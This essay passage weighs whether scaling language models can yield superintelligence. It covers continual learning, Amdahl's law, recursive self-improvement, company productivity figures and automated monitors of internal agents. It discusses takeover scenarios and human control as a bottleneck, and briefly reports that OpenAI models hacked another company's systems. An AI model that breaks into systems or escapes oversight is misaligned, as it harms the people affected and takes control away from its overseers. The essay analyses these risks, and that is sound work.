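Results from Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, suggest that some of what people learn from experience is hard to pass on through written records. The team gave models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to reason about a problem from that researcher's newest topic. Another model scored, on a five-point scale, how well the answer matched the researcher's usual way of framing problems. Qwen-3 scored 3.51 both with and without the papers, and Llama 3.1 scored 3.02 with them and 3.03 without. The papers helped the models a little in other respects, such as avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised. A model's scores are a rough measure of something so subtle, and a human colleague might not have done much better.

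New training tends to damage old knowledge, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of continuing to adjust the parameters. For example, a very small network might have two adjustable numbers, both set to 1. It answers an old question by adding them, which gives the right answer, 2. It answers a new question with the first number alone, and the right answer is 5. Training on the new question raises the first number to 5, so the answer to the old question becomes 6. Setting the second number to −3 would make both answers right, but training on the new question doesn't change the second number. Psychologists described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the 1980s.

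Mixing old examples in with the new ones solves the problem of forgetting, but it requires repeating much of the earlier training. Other methods protect the parameters that matter most for old tasks. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes on a new passage, then trained it on those notes. After the model practised writing useful notes, its score on questions about passages no longer in its input rose from 33.5 to 47 per cent. But as it was trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

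Continual learning would answer part of Landgrebe and Smith's objection, because a system that keeps adjusting doesn't need a permanently accurate model of the world. It would also give a model the long exposure to anomalies that Thomas Kuhn says comes before a new framework. Developers can also copy the updated parameters to every other copy of the model overnight, an advantage no scientist has.

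Continual learning would not automatically give a model judgement. The model would still need feedback on which attempts were worth making, and for a research question that feedback may be slow to arrive.

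## Does superintelligence need every part of human cognition?

Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well an intellect performs, and a system can sometimes match a human result without the human ability behind it. This casts doubt on premise 4, that superintelligence needs the abilities that scaling leaves out. If scaling never teaches a model to judge which research questions are worth asking, premise 4 implies that the model could never become superintelligent, but the model might match human results without that ability.

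A superintelligence would have to behave differently from people, because whenever it did better than all of them, it would be doing something none of them would have done. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns behaviour that could have come from a person, so even a repaired version wouldn't rule out superintelligence. By the theorem's standard, a strong chess move is a mistake if no human would have played it.

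Natural selection can produce complex organs without any of the abilities in premise 2. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could turn into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations. That process involves no questions and no understanding of what an eye is for. It relies on an enormous number of trials, so a machine could copy the approach only where each trial takes few resources or there is plenty of time.

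### Which abilities the results require

Choosing research questions is part of a scientist's job, and some scientists do it much better than others. A system that chose worse than those who do it well would fall short in science, which is too large a domain to be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Premise 4 is therefore true almost by definition for this ability. The system could still choose differently from how scientists do, for instance by trying thousands of questions on a small scale and pursuing the few that gave promising results.

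"Setting goals" covers both setting intermediate goals and choosing what to want in the first place. Someone who wants to cure a disease might first aim to find out which protein causes the damage. Any capable agent must set intermediate goals like this, and today's agents already do when they decide to repair a broken program before continuing an experiment. But a capable agent doesn't have to choose its ultimate goal. A barrister can be brilliant even though her clients decide what she argues for. Similarly, a machine with no aims of its own could satisfy Bostrom's definition by outperforming people at every task they gave it.

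A superintelligence doesn't need its own body either, as long as someone or something runs its tests. But it must be able to learn from a few cases, at least when no more exist, as when a new disease has infected only its first patients.

Premise 4 is therefore weak for bodies and for aims of one's own, but strong for judgement and for learning from scarce data. Judgement and learning from scarce data are also among the abilities for which nobody has shown a clear trend as models grow. Critics therefore have a narrower but better argument than the one they started with.

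### A machine that builds its successor

Even if superintelligence needs good judgement, people may not have to work out on their own how to build a system that has it. Scaling might produce a system that is excellent at routine AI research and poor at much else. That system could then help find a training method that supplies what scaling didn't. In that case, the critics would be right that scaling alone doesn't produce superintelligence, but scaling would still have helped to produce it.

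The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in 1965. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good had in mind a machine that already surpassed people at everything, but the indirect route only needs one that is strong at AI research.

Current methods suit AI research better than most sciences, because its experiments run on computers and many produce a score within hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company gives every new model a program that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the program run faster without changing the result. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs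 four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. As Anthropic points out, these figures depend on how slow the original program was. They are therefore useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but they don't measure how much faster real training could become.

A machine that improves AI doesn't necessarily start an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that Good overlooked diminishing returns. Suppose the efficiency of training methods stands at 100 and a year's research adds 10, which is growth of 10 per cent. Better methods produce better AI, which helps with the research, and efficiency eventually reaches 200. What happens next depends on how much a year's research adds at that point:

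- If it adds 15, growth has slowed to 7.5 per cent, and the process is fizzling out.
- If it adds 20, growth is still 10 per cent.
- If it adds 30, growth has risen to 15 per cent, and progress speeds up even though people contribute no more than before.

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs only if each improvement makes later ones easier by more than the growing difficulty of the problems makes them harder.

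They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve training methods from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. For example, a system might learn to train networks at a hundredth of the present cost and be no better at telling an important question from a trivial one. This is a good reply for a critic, because the loop would then keep improving the abilities that models already have.

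But the two kinds of ability can affect each other. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system chasing higher scores might discover a method of continual learning that needs few examples. Models would probably need such a method to acquire judgement at all. People disagree about whether routine research is likely to find one. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A critic can answer that continual learning may need one of those rare ideas. Anthropic partly concedes this, allowing that more data and computing power might never produce a great researcher's judgement, in which case the field would need a new design.

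### How much one slow step holds back the rest

A machine that does most of AI research still has to wait for the part it can't do. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computer programs in 1967, and Amdahl's law now refers to the formula

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where p is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a machine can do 90 days' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 19 days. It is 5.3 times as fast, not ten.

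| How much faster the machine does its share (s) | Machine can do 90% (p = 0.9) | Machine can do 99% (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Instantly | 10 times | 100 times |

In the first case, the last 10 days remain however fast the machine gets, so the project can never become more than 10 times as fast. In the second case, one day remains and the limit is 100 times. Once the machine is fast, the number of kinds of work it can do matters much more than how quickly it does them.

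Sceptics can fairly use this formula against an intelligence explosion, because research can't speed up without limit while people still do a tenth of it. But a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one. People would also have a strong reason to automate more of the remaining tenth, and each part they automated would increase the maximum speed-up.

Anthropic's engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person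 to respond. By Amdahl's formula, an agent that worked instantly would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast. The waiting may waste little time, though, because one person can keep several agents going and answer each in turn.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in AI development itself. If training a model involves two costly processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Progress then stalls after a "growth spurt". Some components also have a natural maximum. For example, code that runs a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

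### When cheap work can replace scarce work

Amdahl's formula assumes that every project needs its steps in fixed proportions. Researchers can often do more of a step that has become faster and less of a slow one, which economists call substitution. Suppose a researcher with good judgement runs one experiment a week, and one in four succeeds. A machine with poor judgement succeeds only once in 40 experiments but runs 100 a week. By testing more, the machine makes up for its poor judgement and averages 2.5 successes a week, while the researcher averages one every four weeks.

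This can make the ceiling much less restrictive where tests are quick and the score is reliable. It doesn't help with questions that take five years to test or have no score.

Even quick experiments use computing power, and 100 of them use about 100 times as much as one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers grew faster than the supply of computers, they would have to queue for machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

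Some evidence also suggests that better methods help mainly in very large training runs. If so, faster research would achieve little until developers had built more data centres, which depend on electricity, money and local consent. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the companies report about their own research

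Nearly all the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic has published the most.

| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| About 4 times as much output | Median guess of 130 research staff in March 2026 about the effect of Mythos Preview | People tend to overestimate the help they get |
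| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI research | Share of work in August 2026 | The company rated its own records |

Anthropic says that the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that the second is probably somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good as it used to be, the extra code would still imply that researchers get more than twice as much done. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report that drew on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and question framing. But METR thought Anthropic had also overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

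The third figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint puts the share at less than 1 per cent in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 per cent in March. Both report that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

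A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year is steep. But if the figure measures shares of working time, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly while nothing else changed, Amdahl's formula gives a research speed only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

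OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own systems. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. The rise suggests researchers find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner their projects finish.

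Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. Claude models were given the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's next step. Opus 4.5's proposal was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

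The choice of moments favoured the models, because the researcher had gone wrong in every one. When Anthropic used 127 moments in which the researcher had made a good choice, the models' ideas won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is still some evidence against a fixed limit on judgement. But choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than deciding what to investigate, and a model from the same family judged the ideas.

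### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures to estimate roughly whether AI progress already contributes to further AI progress. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In the historical data, research effort and the efficiency of training methods both roughly tripled each year. To keep up that pace without more people or computers, AI would have to supply the extra effort. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points, so a 7-point gain would have to make the next round of research about three times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15 per cent more research effort for each point, though it is nearer 17 per cent if the gains compound.

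They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI now makes engineers 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff guessed, each point has added about 9 per cent to their productivity, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. That is well below the threshold, even though the staff's guess is probably too high.

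This is a reasonable argument that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but a poor basis for predicting that none will. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The estimate also leaves out the extra computers bought with the money that better AI earns, although the paper models that effect separately. In METR (2026), a short commentary on the paper, two of its authors review the possible bottlenecks and find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

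*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the speed of an acceleration would also depend on the delay between an improvement in AI and researchers benefiting from it. If developers need six months to train, test and install each new model, the feedback loop can repeat only twice a year, however strong it is. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

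So the indirect route is possible but unproven. It weakens the critics' conclusion more than their premises, because premises 3 and 4 could both be true and scaling could still lead indirectly to superintelligence.

### People and instruments as the missing parts

Developers can also leave an ability out of the machine and have people supply it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 per cent, no better than the weak model alone, to 100 per cent, as good as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly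 to full-sized models.

In other sciences, technicians and laboratory robots could run the tests while people chose the problems. The combined system would then have everything listed in premise 2, though no single part would.

Whether a company of people and machines would be superintelligent depends on what we count as the intellect. Bostrom allows for a collective superintelligence made up of many lesser minds, so the company could qualify if it far outperformed every existing organisation in nearly all domains, though the model inside it would not. We could test how much the people contribute by replacing leading scientists with ordinary graduates. The more the results worsened, the more they had depended on the scientists' judgement. Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well without a human idea to start from, though people had already settled how to measure success.

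The distinction matters for safety because a system that needs people to choose its problems stops when they refuse. A lasting lack of judgement or aims would therefore give people some control, though that control depends on their willingness to use it. A company whose agents spend most of their time waiting for a person can go faster by asking that person less often, and it will be under pressure to do so if its competitors do. But the slow human step in Amdahl's formula is also where people can notice a mistake.

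### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Superintelligence requires excellence in virtually all domains, but a system that excels in only one or two can cause great harm. For example, a system can search software for flaws without having a body or being able to pose deep new problems. It also doesn't need to come up with its own goal, because a person can give it one in a sentence.

Models were already very good at finding software flaws in 2026. By Anthropic's own count, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic says defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them.

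In computer security, a bottleneck is a reason for concern rather than comfort. Slow trials in medicine delay the benefits of a fast machine, but the slow step in security is repairing software, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the repair. A lasting shortage of people to fix software would therefore make a capable model more dangerous, even if the model never improved again.

Harm can also happen without anyone intending it. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company's systems. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, but it involved models that weren't superintelligent.

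The critics' argument matters more for some dangers than for others. In one familiar scenario, a machine far cleverer than all of humanity takes control and people can't get it back. If scaling can't produce such a machine, and the indirect route fails too, that scenario becomes less likely or at least more distant. The argument gives little reason to worry less about a large cyberattack on hospitals or power supplies, which would need only the abilities that scaling already improves.

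### Distraction and power

Farrell and colleagues write that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems" of large models, and they blame both enthusiasts and pessimists. The problems they have in mind are like the effects that writing, print and markets had earlier. One example is the old conflict between people who produce information and those who distribute it. A newspaper wants a high price for its reporting, while a company that trains models on that reporting wants to pay little. If the company pays too little, the reporting may stop, and future models will have less to summarise. Farrell and colleagues also warn that concentrated ownership of large models may make it easier for the owners to profit at other people's expense.

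These problems are real whatever happens to superintelligence, and some effects are already measurable. Wilmers and colleagues report that the share of junior positions in Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen, and Business Today puts it at 9 per cent, down from 27. But Farrell and colleagues don't show that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Some remedies would address both. For example, outside inspectors with access to a company's records could check how it uses other people's writing and whether its agents stay under control. The claim about distraction doesn't depend on premise 3. Even if scaling were certain to produce superintelligence in thirty years, it would be a mistake to neglect newspapers and young programmers in the meantime.

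Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the debate confuses capability with power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained mostly through tools and institutions, without becoming cleverer as a species. A model could therefore outscore every human on every test and still have very little power if nobody gave it access to anything important. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They recommend ordinary precautions from engineering and security, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs.

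This is a useful correction to arguments that go straight from high intelligence to domination. It applies to superintelligence from any source, so someone who rejects the argument about summarising can still accept it. One weakness is that a model that can break into computer systems can gain access nobody gave it, and to that extent capability does turn into power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, who can use them before releasing a program. That is plausible for new software, but less so for old software with a long backlog of unfixed flaws.

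Companies are also granting access quickly. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another automatic system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer examination, and about 50 of them reach a person.
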